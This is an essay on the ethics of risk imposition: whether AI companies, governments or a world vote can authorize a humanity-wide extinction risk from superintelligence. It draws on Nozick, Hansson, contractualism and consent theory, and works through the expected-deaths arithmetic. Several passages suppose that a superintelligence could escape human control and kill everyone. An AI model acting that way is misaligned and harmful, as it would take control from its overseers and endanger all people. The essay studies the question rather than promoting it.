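# Who has authority to accept humanity-wide risk from advanced AI

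## What it means to accept a risk for everyone

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers, and several of the people running these companies, think such a system might escape human control and kill everyone. Philosophers call it risk imposition when someone exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Drivers and factory owners impose risks on their neighbours every day, usually under rules the neighbours helped make. A company that risked human extinction would impose that risk on all eight billion people alive, and there is no agreement on who, if anyone, has the authority to accept it for them.

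In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this with the position of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. The release also offered a benefit and carried some chance of disaster, and Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were, in Häggström's view, at stake.

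OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that outcome does not settle whether anyone had the right to take the risk. A driver who jumps a gap in a bridge puts his passengers at risk even if the car lands safely.

Häggström lists three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster, the stakes are vastly larger, and the taxi driver asked his passengers first. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The point about stakes is less clear than he makes it, since the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than saving five minutes. Two further differences bear on authority. The passengers chose to get into the taxi, and so accepted the ordinary dangers of traffic (though not the jump), whereas most people made no such choice about AI companies. A driver with three passengers can also ask each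 of them and treat one refusal as final, which looks unworkable with eight billion people.

In the taxi, the people who would save the five minutes are the people who might die. With AI, the people who would gain and the people at risk overlap much less. The decision lies with the executives and boards of a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The danger falls on everyone, including people in countries that have no such company. The executives share that danger, as a taxi driver shares his passengers' risk, but this doesn't give them the authority to accept it for everyone else. The gains might also be uneven. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a successful transition could bring very long and healthy lives to people in general, but that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than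 others, and that those who take part in the launch might collect disproportionate profits and glory. He also finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. So even a well-meaning executive has no single interest of humanity to act on.

### Five things that permission can mean

People who argue about whether AI companies "have permission" may mean any of five things. Consent is a person's informed and voluntary agreement to be exposed to a risk. Authorization is permission from a person or body entitled to decide for a group. Legitimacy is a body's right, as distinct from its power, to make a decision that others should respect. Legal permission here means only that no law forbids the act. Finally, people may mean that a risk is worth taking because the prospects are better with it than without it, regardless of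 who decides.

Medical research separates consent from authorization. Dwayne Godwin describes in *Non Compos Machinae* how, before an American trial of a new treatment begins, a review board weighs the possible benefits against the harms and requires the consent of the participants. Even with the board's approval, a researcher ordinarily cannot enrol someone who refuses, and a trial the board has rejected cannot go ahead just because someone volunteers. Most public decisions require only authorization. A parliament can approve a power station without the consent of everyone who lives downwind. If a government or a world body approved the building of superintelligence, it would also be giving authorization without the consent of many of the people affected.

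An act can be lawful even if nobody has authorized it. In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges found unanimously that international law contains no specific authorization of these weapons, and by eleven votes to three that it contains no comprehensive and universal prohibition of them. The lack of authorization did not by itself make their use unlawful. By the president's casting vote, however, the court held that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, and it left open the extreme case of a state fighting for its survival.

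An act can also break no law without being the exercise of a right. The same court later drew this distinction when it considered Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010), the judges had to decide only whether international law prohibited the declaration, and they took no position on whether Kosovo was entitled to make it. Similarly, even if an AI company is right that no statute forbids its next model, legal permission doesn't settle whether others ought to respect its decision, which is a question of legitimacy.

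Having the power to impose a risk does not establish the right to impose it either. Häggström's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the project went ahead with the first test in July 1945. Three physicists who had studied the problem wrote that further work on it was "highly desirable". Häggström dates their report to 1946, the year after the test, so it is imperfect evidence of the information decision-makers had. The United States government had the power to order the test, but it is much harder to say what gave it the right to accept even a small chance of extinction for people in Brazil or India, who did not know the test was taking place.

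Bostrom's paper is the best example of why we should separate whether a risk is worth taking from whether anybody has authorized it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and his models suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for people now alive. But in that comparison, the patient decides. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient against her will would wrong her even if the operation was her best chance. Bostrom does not claim otherwise, and he says that his analysis does not on its own imply particular policies. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply, that the paper contains nothing about consent. People can also consent to a risk that is not worth taking. If all the passengers in the taxi had shouted "yes", the driver would have had their consent, but the jump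 would still have been a terrible bet. Engineers make a similar distinction. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent, voluntary acceptance and benefits as separate factors in whether a risk is morally acceptable.

### Permitting and forbidding

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, critics were asking who gave AI companies the right to release such systems on an unsuspecting world. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, responded by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars, or the Internet. He also asked by what right anyone would take the new systems away now that people had seen what they could do.

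The last of these is a fair challenge, because a ban is also an exercise of authority. Aaronson points out that restricting a technology takes either government force or a strong system of boycotts and shame. But the authority needed to forbid superintelligence may not be enough to permit it. A government that forbids its own companies to build it restrains people who live under its laws, and leaves foreigners no more exposed to AI than before. If the same government lets those companies go ahead, it exposes foreigners to a danger that they cannot vote on, move away from or undo.

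One objection to this is that a ban also has victims. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and someone who expects superintelligence to end most of those deaths will say that a ban keeps people in danger without asking them. The strength of this objection depends on whether withholding a possible rescue counts as imposing a risk. Most people consider it less serious than creating a new danger, but still give it some weight.

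It also matters whether those who want to proceed need permission or those who object must secure a prohibition. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice observed that, in the practice of states, weapons become illegal because they are prohibited, not because authorization is missing. Under a rule like that, anyone may proceed unless a prohibition exists, so opponents of nuclear weapons had to secure one. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) recounts that the General Assembly resolved in 2016 to negotiate a prohibition, and that the resulting treaty entered into force in January 2021, more than 24 years after the opinion. Such treaties bind only the states that join them. The medical review board works under the opposite rule, where nothing starts without approval. Much of the disagreement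 about AI is about which default should apply.

### How large a 2% risk is

Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström says that he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of killing him, and that a new AI model with the same chance of ending civilization would hardly be cause for concern. Permission must begin to matter above some level of risk, but there is no agreed figure for that level.

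Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström later presented this figure as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, which is a broader claim. Some readers mistook it for a forecast. Two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson clarified that the parameter measured the risk he would accept, and that his separate estimate of the probability that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction also happened to be about 2%. His views have since changed, and the 2% is useful here only as a worked example. In 2025 he wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments need a more cautious approach to AI and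 that he should have reached that view sooner.

If a release has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 8 billion, or 160 million. This is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which the release kills everyone and one in which it kills nobody in this way. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance and gets 8,000 deaths, but he is unwilling to base a prohibition on that alone, because theorists have never agreed on how to handle very small chances of very large losses. This worry has much less force at 2%, since people routinely insure against less likely losses.

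Risks also accumulate. If each release carries the same independent chance *p* of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2%, the chance of survival drops below half at the 35th release, from 50.3% to 49.3%. Häggström describes this number as "a few dozen releases".

| Chance of extinction per release | Expected deaths per release | Releases until survival is less likely than not |
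|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 693,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 693 |
| 1% | 80 million | 69 |
| 2% | 160 million | 35 |
| 10% | 800 million | 7 |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption of independence, so the figure of 35 should not be read as a forecast. Under that assumption, getting through one release safely gives no information about the next, and the risk is 2% each time. If instead one hidden fact, such as whether the usual safety methods work at all, decides the outcome of every release, then the first release settles the matter and the chance of surviving all 35 is still 98%. If every release is a tenth riskier than the one before, because the models are more capable, survival becomes less likely than not after only 16.

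Permission for one release does not cover a series of releases. Someone who accepts a 2% risk once has not accepted the combined 51% risk of 35 such releases. To keep the whole series within 2%, each release could carry only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. No single developer can promise this, because the releases come from competing companies, and each controls only its own. Medical review boards have a partial remedy for the same problem. Godwin notes that they can stop a trial when its risks change, so approval holds only while the facts it was based on remain true.

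Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about what would count as permission. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which he thinks would amount to a blanket ban. Others object that no procedure could authorize a risk to all humanity, so nobody can be faulted for lacking one. A reader of Häggström's newsletter made a more practical version of this point, that most decisions in history went ahead without consent or a vote, but agreed that it would be nice to do it differently this time. Bostrom mostly sets aside who should decide and asks what would be best for the people now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They want governments to forbid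 it worldwide, and on their view there is very little for anyone to authorize.

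## Moral theories of exposing people to risk without their consent

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent" as an impermissible imposition. The two works it cites show that some well-known people want nobody to build superintelligence, but they are weaker evidence that lack of consent is the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book from near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, so their case would stand even if consent did not matter. Rost gives the other work, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023), the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). Its actual subtitle is about closing the gates to such systems and what to build instead, and mentions neither consent nor theft.

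Moral philosophers have discussed exposing people to risk without their consent for decades, mostly with cars, factories and vaccines in mind. To compare their theories, suppose that an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making life better for most people.

### Nozick on compensation and prohibition

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) describes a boundary around each person that others may not normally cross. Consent permits crossing it, which is why a surgeon may cut a willing patient. Nozick asks what others may do without consent, and whether compensating the victim afterwards makes it acceptable. Full compensation, as he defines it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

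Nozick gives several reasons to reject a general rule that people may cross others' boundaries as long as they compensate them afterward. Compensation that only just covers the loss gives the whole gain to the person who crossed the boundary, when a negotiation might have divided it. People also fear some acts even if they know they will be compensated. A man who learns that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if so, will spend the month afraid. Paying only those who are injured does nothing for the others who were afraid. And some injuries may be impossible to compensate, in which case a rule that requires compensation forbids the acts that cause them in practice.

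Still, Nozick does not want to forbid every boundary crossing that lacks consent. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or reaching him would cost more than the act is worth. One of his examples is a man who has gone to a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. Nozick would allow some acts of this kind if the victim is paid afterwards, but only when something other than the victim's refusal prevents consent. An AI developer could therefore argue that asking eight billion people costs too much, but not if it would have avoided asking anyway because it expected them to refuse.

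If killing someone violates his rights, it is hard to say how small a chance of killing him also does. Nozick considers a threshold of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size), but he can't find a principled place to set it. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum for harms that are certain, and it is hard to see how it could justify one for harms that are only possible. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) separates how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers will probably not fire, but it would not be abnormal if it did. A 1% danger from AI may be similar if it comes from building systems that nobody knows how to control, in which case it would be worse than an equally probable freak accident.

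Nozick considers three possible rules for a risky act. A society can forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm follows. It can allow the act if those who do it compensate the people they actually harm. Or it can allow the act if they compensate everyone they put at risk, whether or not the harm occurs.

Requiring developers to compensate actual victims would not restrain the AI project. If the project goes well, there are no deaths to pay for, and if it goes badly, nobody is left to pay or be paid. The rule would therefore let the developer impose the risk without paying anything. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggests that the person who causes a death could owe money to the victim's estate, and that people could sell their right to this payment while alive and spend the proceeds. But no company would buy a claim that falls due only when the company, the courts and the currency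 no longer exist.

Paying everyone in advance is at least possible. If each person accepted $1,000 for a 1% chance of death, which is surely too little for many, paying eight billion people would cost $8 trillion for a single project. Some people would refuse any amount. Nozick thought the costs of arranging such payments would be enormous even for everyday risks.

Prohibiting a risky activity can also create a duty to compensate. Nozick imagines a state that forbids an epileptic to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and he loses something important where nearly everyone drives, so the people made safer by the ban should compensate him. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones. An AI company seems closest to the manufacturer, since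 a ban on one kind of system would leave it many other things to sell. People with fatal illnesses have a better claim to compensation, because a ban might take away their only chance of a cure. Nozick's principle doesn't strictly cover them, since nobody has forbidden them to do anything, but the reasoning behind it seems to apply.

A developer might reply that superintelligence is worth the danger. Nozick grants that this sort of reply can succeed. Trains may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with enough chambers would, and a society permits the trains because they are valuable. But somebody has to judge which activities are valuable enough, and he points out that a state of nature has no central body able or entitled to do so. Countries are in a similar position with respect to AI. So his theory gives good reasons to restrain the developer, but it does not identify anyone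 who could lift the restraint.

### Hansson's right and the exception for fair systems

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) revises Nozick's question about small probabilities. He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by the actions of others. This right holds unless something overrides it, so the main task is to specify what can override it.

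Risk analysis usually multiplies each outcome's probability by its badness and adds up the results for everybody. Hansson rejects this approach, using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the one available repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The usual approach favours sending the repairman, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to impose that risk on one man.

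Hansson also objects that expected values are a poor guide to a single gamble, where chance cannot even out, an objection that bears directly on extinction. They are a good guide to a seat-belt law because there are many accidents a year, so a law expected to save 100 lives a year will save about that many. Hansson argues that some extreme events, such as nuclear war, would not average out even if every human decision were based on expected values. The AI project's expected death toll is 80 million, but there is no series of such projects over which deaths would average 80 million.

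Hansson's own answer starts from traffic. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey, so almost nobody could drive if every act that endangered a person had to benefit her. But she may gain from a practice that lets her drive too. Hansson then extends this reasoning to exchanges of different risks. For example, you might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while one of its customers lives beside a factory that makes something for you. He also requires the exchange to be fair, because a society could otherwise give all the dangerous work to one class and leave its members only slightly better off than they would be on their own. He concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage.

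Nozick discusses a similar proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried. People would agree to a pool of "normal" risks of death, in which each person gains the right to impose on others the sort of risk they impose on him. Nozick noticed that the pool is unfair to children who die before they have had a chance to impose risks on others.

AI development is not clearly such a system. A farmer in Kenya and a shareholder in San Francisco share the danger equally, which is better than the arrangement between Hansson's two classes. But the permission that makes traffic reciprocal is no use to the farmer, because neither she nor anyone she could vote for will ever train a frontier model. The United States and China are in a somewhat reciprocal position, since each country's companies endanger the other's citizens. That isn't obviously to anyone's advantage, because each country might prefer that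 both stopped.

A defender of the project should appeal to the wider exchange. The farmer might get better medicine and a much longer life from AI that other people built, just as she uses vaccines from laboratories she has never seen. If the benefits are nearly as large as Bostrom expects, a 1% risk could well be to her advantage. So the project might meet that half of Hansson's test, provided the benefits reach her, which at present depends largely on the goodwill of foreign companies and governments. In ordinary risk analysis, the developer only has to show that a risk is acceptable in total, but under Hansson's rule it would need to give reasons for exposing this particular farmer.

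Hansson's rule covers advantages and their fair division, but not who runs the system. Read literally, it might let a company expose all of humanity to risk without asking, if the company shared the proceeds evenly. This looks like a gap in the rule, or perhaps "equitable" has to include some say over the terms. A pedestrian who thinks traffic has become too dangerous can campaign for a lower speed limit, but the farmer could do very little if the chance of extinction rose from 1% to 5%. On the literal reading, then, AI development could become a fair system of risk-taking. If "equitable" includes a say over the terms, AI development fails the rule now and would still fail it even if the companies gave the farmer money.

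### Contractualism before and after the event

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject on her own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving one woman from a terminal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Her complaint is stronger than any one of theirs, and contractualists don't add the headaches together, so they would save her. By the same reasoning, small gains from AI for eight billion people can't outweigh one person's sufficiently serious complaint.

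When an act puts someone at risk, it is unclear whether her complaint concerns her prospects beforehand or what happens to her in the end. The philosopher Johann Frick defends the first view, called ex ante contractualism. The second is called ex post contractualism. Rüger distinguishes the two views using Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

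If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, Vaccine 1 gives each child a certain 8 and Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. The ex ante view chooses Vaccine 2 because it gives every child better prospects, and the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child when they had to decide. But about 1,000 of the million children will die, and the chance that none will is 0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>. The ex post view chooses Vaccine 1 because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg.

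The same scale can be used for the AI project. These three people, and the values of their lives with and without the project, are invented.

| Person | Life without the project | Life if it succeeds | Prospects with a 1% risk of extinction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill, and AI would bring a cure | 2 | 10 | 9.90 | +7.90 |
| Healthy, with a modest gain | 10 | 11 | 10.89 | +0.89 |
| Healthy, with no gain | 10 | 10 | 9.90 | −0.10 |

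For a healthy person, the project only has to improve life by slightly more than 1% to be worth the risk. The ex ante view is even more permissive. Someone who gains nothing has a complaint of 0.10 against the project, while the ill person has a complaint of 7.90 against a ban. The view does not add complaints together across people, so it implies that the project should go ahead even if only one person is ill and everyone else gains nothing. It seems very odd that one patient's complaint could justify exposing eight billion unwilling people to a risk of extinction. A contractualist could avoid this by letting people complain about having no say as well as about their prospects. Frick's version measures complaints by expected value, so it has no obvious way to count a complaint about having no say.

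The ex post view is not clearly a better defence against extinction, because it relied on the near-certainty that some child would die. With the AI project, the most likely number of deaths is zero. If an ex post contractualist counts the complaint of someone killed by AI at full strength merely because her death is possible, he must forbid the project, along with most of ordinary life. If he discounts the complaint by the 1% chance of the outcome, a loss of 10 becomes 0.10, which is the ex ante figure. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a similar dilemma for public policy in general. Most policies are hard to justify if objections are based on actual outcomes, but basing them on expected outcomes threatens to turn contractualism into cost-benefit analysis.

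### When everyone dies together

A product that gave each of eight billion people a separate 1% chance of death would have the same expected toll as the AI project, 80 million deaths. Each person's chance of survival would also be the same, so the ex ante view treats the two alike if their benefits are the same. On the ex post view, the product is wrong because it is almost certain to kill tens of millions of people, and the AI project is easier to justify because it will probably kill nobody. But anyone who thinks that the end of humanity is much worse than 80 million deaths would consider the AI project worse.

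The theory gives this result because the product's survivors enjoy benefits that others died for, so the dead can complain of unfair treatment, whereas nobody survives an extinction to profit from it. Extinction is fairer in that narrow sense, and what makes it worse is partly a loss that belongs to no one in particular. Contractualists exclude such impersonal losses. They can count some of what is missing as personal, because a mother who dies with her children loses more than her own life. But at a risk of 1%, this changes the figures very little. She would have to score extinction below −89, on a scale where her own death is 0 and her present life is 10, to turn the modest gain in the table into a loss. People not yet born raise further difficulties, since contractualists must decide whether someone who will never exist can complain.

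Rüger rejects the ex ante view because it makes what is permissible depend too much on ignorance. He imagines a vaccine that is useless for 1,000 children with a certain gene. If the doctors have the children's names, the ex ante view forbids choosing this vaccine over Vaccine 1, because those children would be doomed. If a computer failure destroys the list, every child's prospects look excellent again and the vaccine becomes permissible, although nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

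Extinction has no hidden minority of victims, so this objection does not apply to it in the same form. But we may be ignorant about the project itself. Perhaps the developer's safety methods either work or don't, and "1%" only expresses our uncertainty about which. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints by the objective risk instead of by the risk given what people know. If the methods do not work, the objective risk might be close to 100%, and everyone would have a nearly undiminished complaint against a project that looked acceptable on the evidence. This proposal captures something important about how such a project wrongs people, but a regulator could not use it to decide because she doesn't know the objective risk.

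Suikkanen suggests counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. That would help explain why someone who lives through the AI project unharmed could still have a complaint. She spent time under a threat she had not chosen, and the good outcome doesn't cancel that.

### What people would have agreed to

If the project offers nearly everyone better prospects, a developer may say that people would have agreed to it if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Fried's pool of normal risks depends on it, since people never actually met to set up the pool.

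In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. You may not drive off in your neighbour's car and leave a generous sum on her doorstep just because she would have accepted it. Her likely acceptance is a reason to make the offer. Nozick similarly argues that the best way to discover what price two people would have agreed on is to let them negotiate.

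Hypothetical consent has some force when asking is impossible. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger who would die before he could be asked, because the patient would presumably want to live. But most of humanity can be asked about the risk from advanced AI. Asking would be slow and expensive, and Bostrom's argument about deaths from delay makes this a serious drawback, but a surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient without consent just because the patient takes a long time to answer.

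It is also unclear what people would agree to. Hansson notes that no single rule for choosing under risk has won general acceptance, even among philosophers who imagine ideal conditions for the choice. Someone who maximizes expected benefit might accept the AI project, while someone who guards against the worst outcome would refuse if she thought extinction worse than anything that could happen without it. A theorist can get unanimity by assuming that they all use the same rule. But then the rule is doing the work, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. (Actual consent has the opposite trouble, as it gives every person a veto.)

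A developer could perhaps claim to act as a trustee for humanity, without relying on any kind of consent. Rost describes fiduciary theory, which bases authority on an obligation to serve the people under it. People need not have chosen their trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest, and they must be able to dismiss him. A careful developer might meet the first condition. To meet the second, people would need the power to stop the project beforehand, because nobody can dismiss a trustee after an extinction. The developer's good judgement would not make up for the lack of this power. Rost cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that others must obey him.

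### Consenting to something nobody can predict

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that asking people for consent would not solve the problem. He argues that informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, and that nobody, including the developers, can predict or fully explain what a superintelligent system would do. If he is right, even if everyone in the world agreed to the creation of such a system, their agreement would not count as informed consent.

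The record of existing models gives some support to the premise about prediction. Häggström observes that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations in which a model will be used after its release, and that users of recent models have kept discovering new capabilities for many months.

But if unpredictability alone ruled out consent, it would also rule out consent to the first human trial of a drug. Volunteers cannot know what the drug will do to them, because the trial is run to find out. Their doctors can still tell them what happened in animals, which dangers the doctors fear most, and how much remains unknown. A volunteer who understands that the drug might kill her, and that nobody can say how likely this is, has understood what matters most for her decision. It seems a person could understand the AI project equally well and accept it for herself.

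The comparison is less favourable to AI on the safeguards around a volunteer's consent. Doctors usually begin by giving a small dose to a few people. A volunteer can leave the trial, even if she can't undo what the drug has already done, and the review boards that Godwin describes can end it. The trial doesn't endanger people who didn't volunteer. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no opportunity to withdraw or to stop, and it would endanger those who had refused as much as those who had agreed. Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore more convincing for humanity as a whole than for any one person, mainly because one person's consent doesn't cover anyone else, however well she understands the danger.

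If nobody can predict how a system will behave, the 1% chance of disaster is somebody's estimate rather than a known probability, and an honest request for consent would have to say so. Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. In his example, a man who has checked a revolver says he knows it is empty, but he can reasonably refuse if someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

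## The argument that permission from humanity is impossible or unnecessary

When critics say that AI developers are risking everyone's lives without asking, a developer can reply that nobody could have asked. This is the impossibility objection. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Only two things could authorize a risk to all humanity: the consent of every person exposed to it, or a vote among them.
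2. Nobody could obtain the consent of every person, because a single refusal would prevent it.
3. A vote could not replace that consent, because a majority cannot agree on behalf of the minority, and because no vote can settle who is entitled to take part in it.
4. If nothing could authorize an act, nobody who performs it can be at fault for lacking authorization.

If this argument is right, a developer does nothing wrong by going ahead without humanity's permission, though the project might still be wrong for another reason, such as the size of the risk.

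### A veto for every person

Hansson argues that people have a prima facie right not to have risks imposed on them, but he does not think the medical model of informed consent works for large engineering projects. Häggström describes a dilemma. Giving every affected person a veto would block nearly every project that affects many people, and would more or less stop the technological progress that made much of the world richer. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they never agreed to. Hansson thinks it is a mistake to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

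Giving everyone affected by a project a veto becomes unworkable long before the project affects the whole world. Suppose a factory has 10,000 neighbours, and each is 99.9% likely to agree to its plans. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If all eight billion people had a veto, someone would block even a plan to eradicate malaria.

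In medicine, by contrast, one patient can refuse a treatment no matter how many doctors recommend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a central defence of democracy is that large numbers of people can judge well together, but this can't explain the patient's veto, since she is one person and not an expert. A better explanation is that the treatment affects her body and hardly anyone else's. That reason weakens when a project affects millions of people, because one person's refusal decides the matter for all the others.

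Some philosophers try to keep the idea of consent without giving everyone a veto. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* mentions proposals for "group consent" and notes that they remain controversial. (Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change.) Under one such proposal, each person's power over a decision should match her stake in it. Someone who would lose her home to a new railway might get a veto, while someone who would lose a pleasant view would get only a small say. A landowner could not forbid others to use a field that means nothing to her if they would starve without it.

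This seems sensible for railways, but it gives less guidance on superintelligence, which puts everyone's life at stake. If a threat to a person's life is enough for a veto, all eight billion people have one and the project cannot go ahead. If it isn't enough, everyone should have a roughly equal say, with some adjustment for people who have unusually much to gain, such as the gravely ill, which brings the proposal close to one person, one vote.

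A refusal might also count for less if the people refusing caused the problem. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) defend this view about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They argue that consent is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal by the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This gives AI developers little help, because most of the people who might refuse the risk from superintelligence did nothing to create that risk or to cause the diseases superintelligence might cure.

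Häggström accepts that the medical notion of consent is a poor fit for projects on this scale, but he thinks companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". Even if their plans succeed and nobody dies, he expects the plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the whole of society, which he thinks is reason enough to seek consent. He wants AI risk to be a central issue in elections and voters to be well informed about it, and in August 2025 he thought neither was the case.

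Häggström is describing authorization, and calling it that would avoid some confusion. If two-thirds of the world's population voted for superintelligence, about 2.7 billion people would still be exposed to the risk without their consent. Wong distinguishes wanting consent to make a decision legitimate from wanting it to justify a risk to each person who bears it. A vote might make the decision legitimate without justifying the risk to each person.

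Democracies often override minorities. This is justified partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try to win next time. Someone who votes against a new airport can later campaign to close it, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That irreversibility is a reason to require much more than a bare majority, though it doesn't establish how much more. Häggström uses the phrase "solid majority", which could mean 60% or 90%.

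### Who gets to vote

Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. According to Wong, it underlies an influential set of principles for governing geoengineering research. But somebody has to decide who is affected. If that is put to a vote, someone must first decide who may vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this difficulty, known as the boundary problem, in 1983.

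Who is affected can also depend on what the voters decide. A town choosing between two landfill sites, for example, affects different neighbours depending on which site it picks. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle should therefore cover everyone any possible decision might affect. As he recognized, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. It would be strange for a farmer in Kenya to vote on where a Swedish town puts its landfill.

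For superintelligence, Goodin's conclusion is not strange at all. The farmer might die if somebody builds it, and she might miss a cure if nobody does, so she is affected whatever the decision. The same is true of everyone else alive. Of all the decisions one could take, this must be one of the easiest for which to draw the boundary, at least among living people. (Children are an awkward case, since they are exposed and cannot vote in existing national elections.)

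The boundary problem leaves other significant questions open. Somebody has to decide how the question is worded, how large a majority is needed, what happens if the vote fails, and whether people or states vote. In a vote by states, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with 1.4 billion. No vote can settle all of these rules, because some must be in place before it is held.

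But every existing democracy has the same boundary problem, since no country's first electorate was chosen by a vote in which everyone with a claim to take part did so. If that deprived a vote of authority, national parliaments would have none either, and nor would the property and contract laws that AI companies rely on. A developer therefore can't consistently cite the boundary problem against a world vote while appealing to US or Chinese law.

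Authorizing the risk also may not require unanimous consent or a direct vote. Wong thinks that people who insist on everyone's explicit consent often rely, without saying so, on an ideal of participatory democracy. Those who prefer representative democracy may be satisfied if the right institution decides. He cites a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that decisions on geoengineering are legitimate if the political institutions making them are legitimate, represent everyone affected, and respect people's moral rights. Perhaps no institution today meets that standard for the whole world, but that would show only that authorization is unavailable for now, not that it is impossible.

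### If nobody could give permission

Even if permission is impossible, the impossibility objection still needs its last premise, that nobody is at fault for lacking an authorization that nothing could provide. I think most of the objection's problems are in this premise. A developer might defend it by saying that surely nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

That principle is plausible, but it doesn't support the premise. Suppose a quarry owner wants to blast a rock face above a village, but a storm has cut off the road and the telephone lines, so he cannot ask or warn the people below. If he blasted anyway, people would blame him for that, not for failing to ask. His duty was to get the villagers' agreement or wait, and he could have waited. AI developers can also refrain, so a duty to get permission or refrain doesn't require anything impossible of them.

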